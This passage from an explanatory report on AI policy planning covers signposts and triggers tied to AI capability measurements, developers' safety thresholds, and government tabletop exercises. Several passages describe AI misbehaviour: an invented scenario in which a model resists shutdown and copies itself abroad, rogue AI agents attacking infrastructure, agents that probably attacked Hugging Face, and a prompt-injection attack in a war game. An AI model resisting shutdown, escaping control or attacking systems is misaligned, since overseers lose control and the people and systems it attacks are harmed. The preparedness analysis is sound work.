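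That is a good argument against using one uncertain number to decide what a government may consider. It is less persuasive against using probabilities later, once there are options to compare. Analysts can calculate how likely a scenario would have to be before another strategy became better, and leave officials to judge whether it is that likely. RAND analysts did this in an early study of climate policy. They tested carbon taxes, with and without subsidies for clean technology, in 1,611 futures. They then mapped which policy was better at each combination of two probabilities, that of severe climate damage and that of obstacles to the spread of new technology. Taxes alone were better only when both probabilities were fairly low. People with quite different expectations could still prefer the same policy.

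How much the dispute matters depends on the numbers. In the first loss table, anyone who puts the chance of acceleration between 15% and 67% can support staged preparation, so most of the disagreement about AI timelines does not affect the choice. When the jump comes without warning, the choice depends on whether the chance is above or below 36%, and reasonable people could put it well to either side. Full preparation is still the best choice under the regret rule, but an official who puts the chance of acceleration at 10% has good reason to object, since the expected loss is then £10bn for waiting and £39bn for full preparation. The government would need to look for a better strategy or make a judgement about the probability.

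### Asking underwriters for a price

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate such probabilities without relying on past events. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, would estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the cycle would repeat with new or revised stories. The proposal does not require anyone to sell insurance against AI disasters.

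The precedent comes from terrorism insurance, where the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In its 2024 request, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning and scatters radioactive caesium. The request specifies the weight of the explosive, the wind direction and the suburbs the material would reach. With that much detail, an insurer can look up which buildings it covers in the area and how many people work there, which it couldn't do if the scenario were only "a terrorist attack in a big city".

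Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Ordinary risk analysis relies on the first group and so misses most of what could go wrong with a new technology. Each new story moves an event out of the third group and gives the underwriters something to estimate. The paper starts from a standard insurance model, in which catastrophes occur at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. If the underwriters expect a certain kind of attack once in 200 years, with an average loss of £40bn, the expected loss is £200m a year. A government could compare that with the yearly cost of a defence, though it would still need £40bn in the year of the attack.

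The proposal keeps the writers and underwriters independent because people who have spent weeks on a story tend to find it convincing, and an underwriter who helped write it probably would too. Pricing can also calm exaggerated fears. A story that needs ten unlikely steps may be frightening as a whole, but an underwriter has to estimate the chance of each step.

The terrorism precedent supports only half of the proposal, because insurers answering the Atlanta request estimate how much they would lose from the bomb but not how likely it is. Insurers also know a good deal about how explosions and contamination damage buildings, whereas no one has claims data from a runaway AI system. Carpenter and colleagues claim only that the process improves on analyzing past events alone, and they accept that it cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

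Adding up the prices brings back the problem of hidden weights. If each story has a 0.1% chance a year and no two overlap, 20 stories give a total of about 2% and 40 give about 4%. The total then depends partly on how many stories the writers had time to produce. The underwriters would need to allow for stories that nobody has written, and they have no record from which to calculate that allowance.

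Some decisions don't require an exact probability. To choose between staged and full preparation in the first loss table, the government only has to know whether the chance of acceleration is above or below 67%. Several underwriters working separately could produce estimates ranging from 5% to 50% and still agree that the chance is below 67%.

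## Setting signposts and triggers

Staged preparation was the best choice in the earlier loss table only if the government saw a jump coming in time to finish preparing. Its planners therefore have to decide what to watch, what reading should trigger each action, and who should act. Dutch water managers have worked on this problem for years, because they must protect a low-lying delta without knowing how fast the sea will rise or how dry summers will become.

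### Pathways for a Dutch lake

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat, sets out a method and illustrates it with the Rhine delta. One concern was the IJsselmeer, a large lake, separated from the sea by a dam, that supplies much of the northern Netherlands with fresh water in dry summers.

For each policy, planners ask under what conditions it would stop meeting its goal. Haasnoot and her co-authors call such a condition, for example a certain shortage of water, an adaptation tipping point. When it is reached depends on the scenario, early in a future that dries out quickly and late in a mild one. The figures below are invented.

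| Policy for the lake | Extra summer demand it can meet, million m³ | Fails in a dry future | Fails in a mild future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present water levels | 100 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Raise the summer level slightly | 250 | 2055 | After 2100 |
| Raise it a lot, with new dykes and locks | 600 | After 2100 | After 2100 |

Planners draw the policies as lines on something like a metro map, with years along the bottom. A line ends where its policy stops working, and stations mark the points where managers can switch to another policy. In the dry future, they could keep the present levels until 2035, raise the lake slightly until 2055 and then raise it a lot. The map also shows which early choices would close a route. If towns build houses along the low shore, a large rise in the lake becomes far more expensive, so it may be worth keeping that land empty now.

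The trigger has to come early enough for the work to be finished before the tipping point. If new dykes and locks take 15 years to build and the dry scenario requires them by 2055, work must start by 2040. The managers would estimate water demand and river flow for 2040 in the dry scenario, and start building when they see those values, whatever the year. The plan also includes smaller corrections, and a full reassessment if conditions move outside the range the scenarios covered.

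Dutch managers can take several years to check whether a run of dry summers is a trend or chance. AI planners have less time, because one of their signposts can double while they are still checking.

### Calculating a trigger

Suppose the length of task that AI agents complete half the time doubles every d months, and that an action takes L months to take effect. If the length is X when the government acts, the trend will carry it to X × 2^(L/d) by the time the action works. A sudden rise of J doublings in the meantime would take it to X × 2^(L/d + J). The government wants the result to be no higher than T, the length at which it expects serious harm. The highest safe trigger is therefore:

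X = T / 2^(L/d + J)

If the threshold is 160 hours (about a month of full-time work) and the doubling time is four months, the trend alone adds three doublings during the 12 months a law takes, so the trigger is 160/2^3, or 20 hours. To allow for a jump of two more doublings, the government has to act at 160/2^5, or 5 hours.

| Lead time, months | Doubling time, months | Trigger with no jump, hours | Trigger allowing for two extra doublings, hours |
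|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 49 | 12 |
| 12 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 95 | 24 |

The electricity regulator's generators take eight months to arrive. If AI stays on trend, the original trigger of a one-week task is right for a threshold of 160 hours. With the three-doubling jump in the regulator's scenario, the trigger should have been 5 hours. Reserving generators to cut delivery to three months would raise it to 12 hours, even with the jump.

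Nobody can measure J in advance, so planners have to assume a value. Each extra doubling they allow for halves the trigger, and if they allow for enough of them, the trigger falls below what AI can already do, which means acting now. Planners still have to decide how cautious to be, but using the formula requires them to state their assumption as a number that others can challenge.

A trigger based on time horizons also treats all doublings as alike. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, which is somewhat reassuring for triggers set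 at several hours. Planners should still not estimate the size of a future jump from how quickly AI progressed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

### Reading the signpost

Neither the 20-hour nor the 5-hour trigger would have worked in 2026. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The whole interval is above 5 hours, so AI had almost certainly passed that trigger already. The 20-hour trigger lies inside the interval, so nobody could tell whether AI had reached it. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at the recent rate.

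The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks that were long enough. A May notice in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the limit on reliable measurements at 16 hours, which is below the 20-hour trigger. A government that had chosen that trigger would have been waiting for a measurement that METR could not reliably make.

METR has since published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work needs judgement. METR asked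 models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks extend the range of the measurements, but a trigger based on coding could still fire well before AI is any good at deciding what to research.

Lead time includes delays in measurement. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and it does not promise to evaluate every important model. If a reading arrives three months after the developer first has the model, a law that takes 12 months needs 15 months of lead time, and the trigger drops from 20 hours to 12.

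The scale used to measure models can change. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 models and the figures shifted somewhat. It corrected a separate error in March. A written trigger therefore has to specify the test version and what happens when it changes.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The task lengths were much less certain. METR bases them on how long people take, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people could shift every length by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months. Planners can therefore trust the doubling time, d, more than the task length, X, which is a problem because the trigger depends on X.

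Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the more basic objection that test tasks are much tidier than real work. His evidence includes data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On that measure, AI had not reached even the 5-hour trigger in October.

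If Naam is right, a government that relied on METR's figures would act too early. But an attacker's tasks may also be tidy, since a program either breaks into a computer or doesn't. The regulator should choose tasks that resemble an attack on the grid, while a ministry worried about automated research has more reason to use a record like OpenAI's.

### If-then commitments

AI developers already have their own triggers. Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), proposed promises that take effect only if a model gains a stated ability. If a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, for example, its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily obtain that help. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever arrive can accept the same promise, because those who think it won't expect the promise to require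 very little of them.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the tests behind these promises as trip wires rather than forecasts, because they set out who will act and how without predicting when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers often place an alert below the dangerous level, which serves the same purpose as the gap between X and T. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off such alerts, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a threshold had been crossed. Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out also lowers the trigger, and it helps most when tests are poor.

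Developers' promises are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the wording that three leading developers used.

| Developer | Threshold for AI research | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the rate expected without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation | None |
| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates because of AI | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
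| OpenAI | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |

Anthropic listed cyberattacks in an earlier version of its policy without settling on a threshold, and dropped the category in February 2026. It still tests whether its models can carry out cyberattacks, but it has not committed to respond to any result. Google DeepMind bases its cyber threshold on expected harm, while OpenAI bases its own on what a model can do, so the same model could cross one threshold and not the other.

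Many thresholds also measure how much risk a new model adds compared with existing AI systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks look normal. If each model is 20% more useful to attackers than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the newest model is about six times as useful to them as the original.

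Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for AI research of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They reason that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds imply the same amount of extra progress. Twice the normal rate for a year gives 24 months of progress, 12 more than usual, and five times the normal rate for three months gives 15 months, also 12 more than usual.

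They tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 145 for a model released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 in the earlier trend. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast, which is well below the rule's minimum.

Although the totals are equal, the triggers can be met at very different times. A company that doubles its pace and stays there meets Anthropic's condition after a year but never meets the common minimum. The common minimum also measures gains that developers made before the newest model could help them. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the rule as a floor that every company should be able to accept. A government that wants warning would need to set its own trigger much lower. It would also need a fixed baseline,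 as they recommend, because a trend that is continually updated with recent gains may never show a break.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In autumn 2026 people disagreed about whether a trigger with a clear numerical threshold had fired. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). As of October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

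The threshold is 2, near the middle of that interval. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

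Outsiders cannot check these readings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy. His reason is serious, but withholding the evidence leaves the company to judge whether it has reached its own trigger.

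The readings also rose within weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an Anthropic document six weeks earlier had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He adds that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed except for one step up at Mythos. The test scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made the acceleration clear. A government that relies on public tests would have missed it, so the trigger has to include access to internal results. OpenAI has called for a law requiring developers to track and publish such indicators.

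The quantity a trigger measures also matters a great deal. Anthropic staff with access to the strongest internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's progress had only doubled. Cotra explains how both could be true. AI progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the work done, so the work has to increase by 2^2 to 3^2, or 4 to 9 times. The easier ideas also run out sooner, which raises her rough estimate to 10.

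These assumptions are simple, and people often misjudge their own productivity. But if she is roughly right, a trigger set at "researchers five times as productive" would already have fired, while one set at "progress five times as fast" would still be far off.

### When developers had to act

A voluntary trigger depends heavily on the company that wrote it. Anthropic had promised to pause development of a model if it could not make the model safe enough. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

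The argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem, and Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI also take account of what other developers do. But a promise that depends on having a lead is weakest in a close race, when developers face the most pressure to cut corners. A government that had counted on the pause would have lost part of its plan without any change in AI capability. It should treat a developer's policy as an assumption and changes to the policy's wording as a signpost.

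Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In August, the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened security controls. It acted before it had proof that the model had reached that level, and while the model was still inside the company, when containment is easiest.

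The halt covered only work that did not meet the new controls, and in early September OpenAI began to release the model to selected customers. The threshold may also not have been the only reason for the halt. In July OpenAI had found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company would have had reason to tighten security even without a written threshold. The August halt is evidence that a developer can stop work at short notice, but weaker evidence that a trigger made it do so.

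### Automatic trip wires or a review?

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that start a reassessment rather than commit anyone to a fixed response. Planners should revise any plan that relies on long timelines if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research. The RAND team thinks annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly. It also trusts several imperfect signals more than a single definitive measure, a view supported by the 20-hour trigger, which cannot be read.

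If a trigger only starts a review, people can argue about whether it has fired until it is too late to respond. A company or ministry that dislikes the likely outcome can usually find grounds in the data to question the measurement. Mengesha and colleagues compare AI thresholds with climate negotiations, in which disputes over where the limits lie have blocked joint action.

In the Netherlands, a computer forecasts the water level at Rotterdam and automatically closes the Maeslant storm barrier if the forecast reaches about three metres above normal. This automatic trigger works because engineers can forecast water levels well, a needless closure only delays ships, the barrier can open again, and nobody gains by misreporting the water level. Few AI measures meet these conditions, and a company can tune its models to a test or delay a release to stay under a limit.

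Part of the disagreement disappears if planners count the review as lead time. A government that wants a month to deliberate before a 12-month action can set L at 13 and lower the trigger from 20 hours to 17. It can still reconsider, but the discussion starts slightly earlier. The review needs a deadline and a stated action that goes ahead if the government hasn't decided by then.

The number of signals required to trigger a response can depend on the cost of that response. Suppose a regulator has three independent signposts. Each has a 10% chance of a false alarm in any year and a 30% chance of missing a real jump.

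| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of missing a real jump |
|---|---|---|
| Act if any one fires | 27% | 3% |
| Act if two fire | 3% | 22% |
| Act only if all three fire | 0.1% | 66% |

The regulator could call in its engineers after any one signal, since a false alarm would waste only a few days' work, but wait for two before ordering the generators. Waiting for all three would be foolish for anything urgent. Real signposts are not independent, because several may use the same tests or rely on figures from the same company, so combining them helps less than it would if they were independent.

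Automatic responses seem best suited to minor measures that are easy to reverse, such as more frequent tests, notice to other governments or a short hold on a release. Measures that would do lasting damage if the alarm were false are better decided after review. In both cases, officials should agree beforehand who acts and under what legal power, since that preparation is useful whichever way they decide.

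### Actions that cannot wait

Planners can turn the formula round to find how much warning they have. From a present level X, the time until AI reaches the threshold is:

warning = d × (log₂(T/X) − J)

If X is 12 hours, T is 160 hours and the doubling time is four months, the warning is 15 months without a jump and 7 months with a jump of two doublings. METR's reading is from February 2026, so AI would reach the threshold in May 2027 or, with the jump, in September 2026. Subtracting each action's lead time, taken from the earlier examples, gives the latest month in which the government could safely have started it.

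| Action | Lead time | Latest start, no jump | Latest start, two extra doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the minister who decides | Days | May 2027 | September 2026 |
| Generators, with a reservation | 3 months | February 2027 | June 2026 |
| Generators, without one | 8 months | September 2026 | January 2026 |
| A new law | 12 months | May 2026 | September 2025 |
| A secure computing centre | 24 months | May 2025 | September 2024 |

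By the end of November 2026, the dates for the last three actions had passed even if AI stayed on trend, and every date had passed in the column that allows for a jump. The dates are right only if METR's February reading was right and the threshold is in the right place. If Naam is right about real work, they would all be later. But a planner who accepts the figures has no reason to wait for a signpost before starting the law or the computing centre.

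If the government misses a date, it should shorten the lead time rather than give up, because harm at 160 hours would probably not arrive all at once. The government can rent computing space, reserve generators, or look for powers in existing law while parliament debates new ones.

Other measures need no trigger, or can safely wait for events. Sarma and colleagues would continue investment in innovation whatever people believe about timelines, and would adjust support for workers once displacement shows up in the labour market. Waiting to adjust support is reasonable if jobs disappear over months or years and help still works after the first losses. Waiting is much less reasonable for emergency response, because the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggested that governments often could not improvise what they needed.

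Large and irreversible actions fall between these cases. A ministry can wait for strong evidence before it decides to close data centres, but before then it needs a law that permits the closure, a list of sites and people trained to check that the machines are off.

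## Rehearsing decisions in exercises

A ministry can have the law, the list of sites and the trained staff it needs to close a data centre and still not know whether its officials could use them together at two in the morning. The lawyer may read the law more narrowly than the minister, or the company may tell the ministry one thing and the security service another. A tabletop exercise can reveal such problems in a few hours, because participants have to say what they would do while someone writes down where they get stuck.

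### Building and running an exercise

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours working through a crisis caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND built one of them, Robot Insurgency. The table compares it with an invented exercise for a government that wants to be able to order a dangerous AI system offline within a day.

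| Part | Robot Insurgency | The government's exercise (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to advise the president after a huge cyberattack | Whether to order a company's data centre offline |
| Roles | The president's senior security advisers | The minister, a lawyer, the security service, the electricity regulator and the company |
| Opening situation | Hijacked vehicles, robots and utilities have killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it | A developer reports that an unreleased model has resisted a shutdown |
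| New information | A week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls | Three hours later, the company finds a copy running in another country |
| Record | The issues that decisions depended on, and the abilities and plans that players wanted | The time of each decision and the legal power behind it |
| Report | A comparison of four runs | A list of gaps, with a person and a date for each |

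Designers settle on the decision first because the rest of the exercise has to force someone to make it. If they start from a frightening story, they can easily fill two hours without anyone having to choose. The new information should test the first choice. In the invented case, the minister's first choice may have relied on a law that covers only domestic data centres.

At the start of each turn, an expert briefs the players and answers their questions. A facilitator, who in Robot Insurgency plays the national security adviser, then leads them through their aims, options and the likely consequences. At the end of the exercise, the facilitator asks them to judge their first decisions given what they learned later. Some groups also backcast, working out what could have prevented the crisis or reduced the damage. Notetakers record what the players ask for and what their arguments imply they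 lack.

RAND sets the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are otherwise much as they are today, so any gap they find probably exists now. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat an exercise with many groups. Larger war games can model a crisis in more detail, but they last for days and can take a year to plan.

Repeating an exercise with different groups helps because one group can easily miss a problem. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups pointed out that the rogue AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications network everyone was relying on to coordinate the response. If a quarter of all groups would notice this, there is a 75% chance that a single group misses it, but only about a 6% chance that ten independent groups all do.

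### Two Moonshots

By October 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of the researchers behind the series. RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

The first published report, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), also titled *Infinite Potential*, covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200bn on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it equates with AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

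Players stressed that the government needed its own understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad, and an agreed way of working with the companies that develop it. Many wanted more capital investment and looser energy rules. They also saw opportunities to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players in the exercise disagreed about what the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. How players defined AGI also affected how much time they thought they had, and therefore what they wanted to tell the president.

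The most obvious gap was that the government could not check the company's claim. It also had no quick way to assess whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. To answer such a request within days, a government would need technical staff and access to the company's results beforehand. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold raised the same difficulty.

### Robot Insurgency

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, what players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected.

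| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Necessary partner |

A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Players in every run therefore wanted a faster way to trace AI-assisted attacks, and a channel for discussing rogue AI with China, set up before any crisis.

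Meanwhile the players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues call these no-regret responses, but the term doesn't fit all of them. Isolating a data centre could stop payments or hospital systems, and the players said their emergency measures would have large social and economic effects that they could not estimate.

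Players in all four runs wanted to shut down vulnerable machines and infrastructure, but they didn't know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could do it. Without a better list, they used the broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security classes as critical. A minister deciding what to shut down needs something more specific than "energy" or "transport". The government would also need the cooperation of companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Two groups that worked backwards from the crisis raised concerns that putting a shutdown switch in every networked product could harm security and civil rights.

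Two groups also discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement on what civilians should do. Some players wanted civilians to help, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that people might wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Both groups agreed that the government needed a message prepared, but it is hard to write one before deciding what to ask people to do.

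### Viral Uplift

In Viral Uplift, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject specialists.

Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted ways to monitor the spread of the weapons, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Biological surveillance is useful whether a virus comes from a laboratory or from nature, so a government can justify it without settling how much AI adds to the danger.

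The players could not agree on whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes the problem altogether. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and when a state should threaten or retaliate. Restricting models could hold back science and commerce, while focusing on dangerous people is less disruptive but requires knowing who they are.

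### A cyber crisis in three European capitals

Girven also announced a report on a scenario called Cyber Surprise. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, have used the Day After format to rehearse a cyber crisis with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet members.

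In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, an AI model from a company the state has publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. The cabinet can pressure the company but would have to admit its own mistake and damage a strategic asset. Then a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download, so pressure on the first company no longer solves the problem. The second turn breaks an assumption behind the first response, much as Assumption-Based Planning does on paper.

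The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one or a routine operational problem. They relied on the developer's own account of its model's risks. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They disagreed on whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

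A government could fix some of these problems before a crisis by agreeing on the threshold, commissioning the assessment and requiring developers that receive public money to share information. International agreements would take longer, and participants found that negotiations were too slow to help once the crisis had begun.

Both the American and European groups lacked an independent way to check what a developer told them. This shared result is some evidence of a wider problem because the countries and crises differed, though RAND helped design both sets of exercises.

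### Games in which the other side can move

In the Day After format, players advise a government and hear what happens next. In Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about an AI race, players compete with one another. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play states and two play technology companies. In each round, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams choose their moves without seeing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. A team can keep some moves secret. With only two policies per round, each team has to prioritize, whereas a group that lists missing capabilities can ask for everything.

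If the American team decides to slow down and negotiate in a Day After exercise, the script determines whether China agrees. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese team decides. It might agree, cheat or use the pause to steal a model, and the Americans have to respond in the next round. The facilitators repeatedly saw international agreements form and then come under strain. They also saw races become destabilising and found that cybersecurity could be crucial.

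The 43 games were mainly for teaching, and the evidence from them is less systematic than one might expect from that many games. It comes from three facilitators who also helped to design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. Each had to judge on the spot whether an unusual move worked, and they regularly discussed their experiences with each other, so their accounts are not independent. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such players may make more realistic technical choices than ministers would, but they are more likely to know the usual arguments about AI races.

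A game takes four to five hours, or about three in abbreviated form. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten it had failed (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). RAND's two-hour format can still work because players don't have to build a history of promises and betrayals.

The AI Futures Project's exercises can last more than six hours. Players act as governments, AI developers, safety researchers and the AI systems themselves. In one version, the person playing the AI systems draws the systems' goals from a range that includes helpful, harmful and mixed ones. The other players therefore can't assume that the AI will betray them just because the exercise is about AI risk.

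The starting assumptions can still decide a game. In one run, an unusually cautious and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the cautious, competent power while the other players behaved as people normally expect, and the AI systems won easily. China had much less leverage over the leading developers. Two games can't show how often either outcome would occur, but they give planners reason to ask whether their strategy would still work if a different government had to lead it.

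### What an exercise can reveal

An exercise is good at revealing gaps in authority, information and coordination because officials can confirm afterwards that the gaps are real, even though the crisis was invented. If nobody in the room knows who may order a shutdown, a lawyer can look it up later. If two agencies each expect the other to call the company, their heads can agree on who will do it.

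Finding no problem in a discussion exercise is weaker evidence than finding one, because players describe actions without carrying them out. Players who say "we would call the company" have not tested whether anyone answers at night. They can approve a shutdown in two hours that would take engineers two days to carry out. A ministry should follow the discussion with small practical tests, such as calling the company's number at night or asking a site to disconnect one machine.

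No exercise can show how likely the event it rehearses is. Every group in Robot Insurgency faced an attack by a rogue AI because the designers put one in the script, so a hundred more runs would only show more about how people respond to that script.

Taking part in an exercise can make the danger feel more likely. *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports this effect in an earlier RAND exercise. The more participants learned and debated, the more seriously they took attacks on information systems, even though companies might build adequate protections as the technology developed. The participants may have learned something true about the weaknesses, or a vivid story may have persuaded them. Officials should not treat the estimates players give at the end of an exercise as fresh evidence of risk.

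An exercise also cannot predict how real leaders would act. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and only seven of those officials had been senior decision-makers. Analysts filled the other 33. RAND asked players to represent the interests of their assigned office without imitating anyone who had held it. In a real crisis, a president might distrust an adviser, worry about an election or be exhausted.

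Real office-holders sometimes take part in exercises. In one war game, US lawmakers faced AI-assisted cyberattacks, including one in which attackers tried to trick an AI system into following malicious instructions (Defense One, 2026). Office-holders know the limits of their offices and can change a law or a budget afterwards. But they also know that nobody will die if they choose badly and that colleagues are watching, so they may act more boldly or more carefully than they would in an emergency.

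### When the designers supply the surprise

The designers of a scripted exercise know every turn in the story in advance, including any that surprise the players. If the designers haven't thought of a way for a capability jump to cause trouble, players are unlikely to face it, no matter how many times they run the same script.

One remedy is to have people outside the design team, who know the plan and will try to break it, write the second turn. Designers can also draw details at random, as the AI Futures exercise does with the AI's goals. In the government's exercise, a die roll could determine whether the dangerous model has one copy, ten copies or an owner who refuses to answer. Random draws produce combinations that no single writer would have chosen, but they can only combine details that someone has already listed.

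An AI system could also play the opponent. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a test, held with NATO defence attachés in November 2025, of whether an AI-powered adversary could credibly imitate a state in an invented Arctic crisis. Such a system might make moves that the exercise's designers had not planned, but they still have to specify its aims and how far it will escalate. A strange move might also reflect a fault in the model rather than anything a state would do, so a human opponent should at least review its choices.

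### When players repeat what they already think

In Two Moonshots, players who feared falling behind China wanted to go faster, and those who feared AI itself wanted an understanding with China. Many of them could probably have said the same before the exercise. If so, the two hours of discussion only recorded their existing opinions as responses to a crisis.

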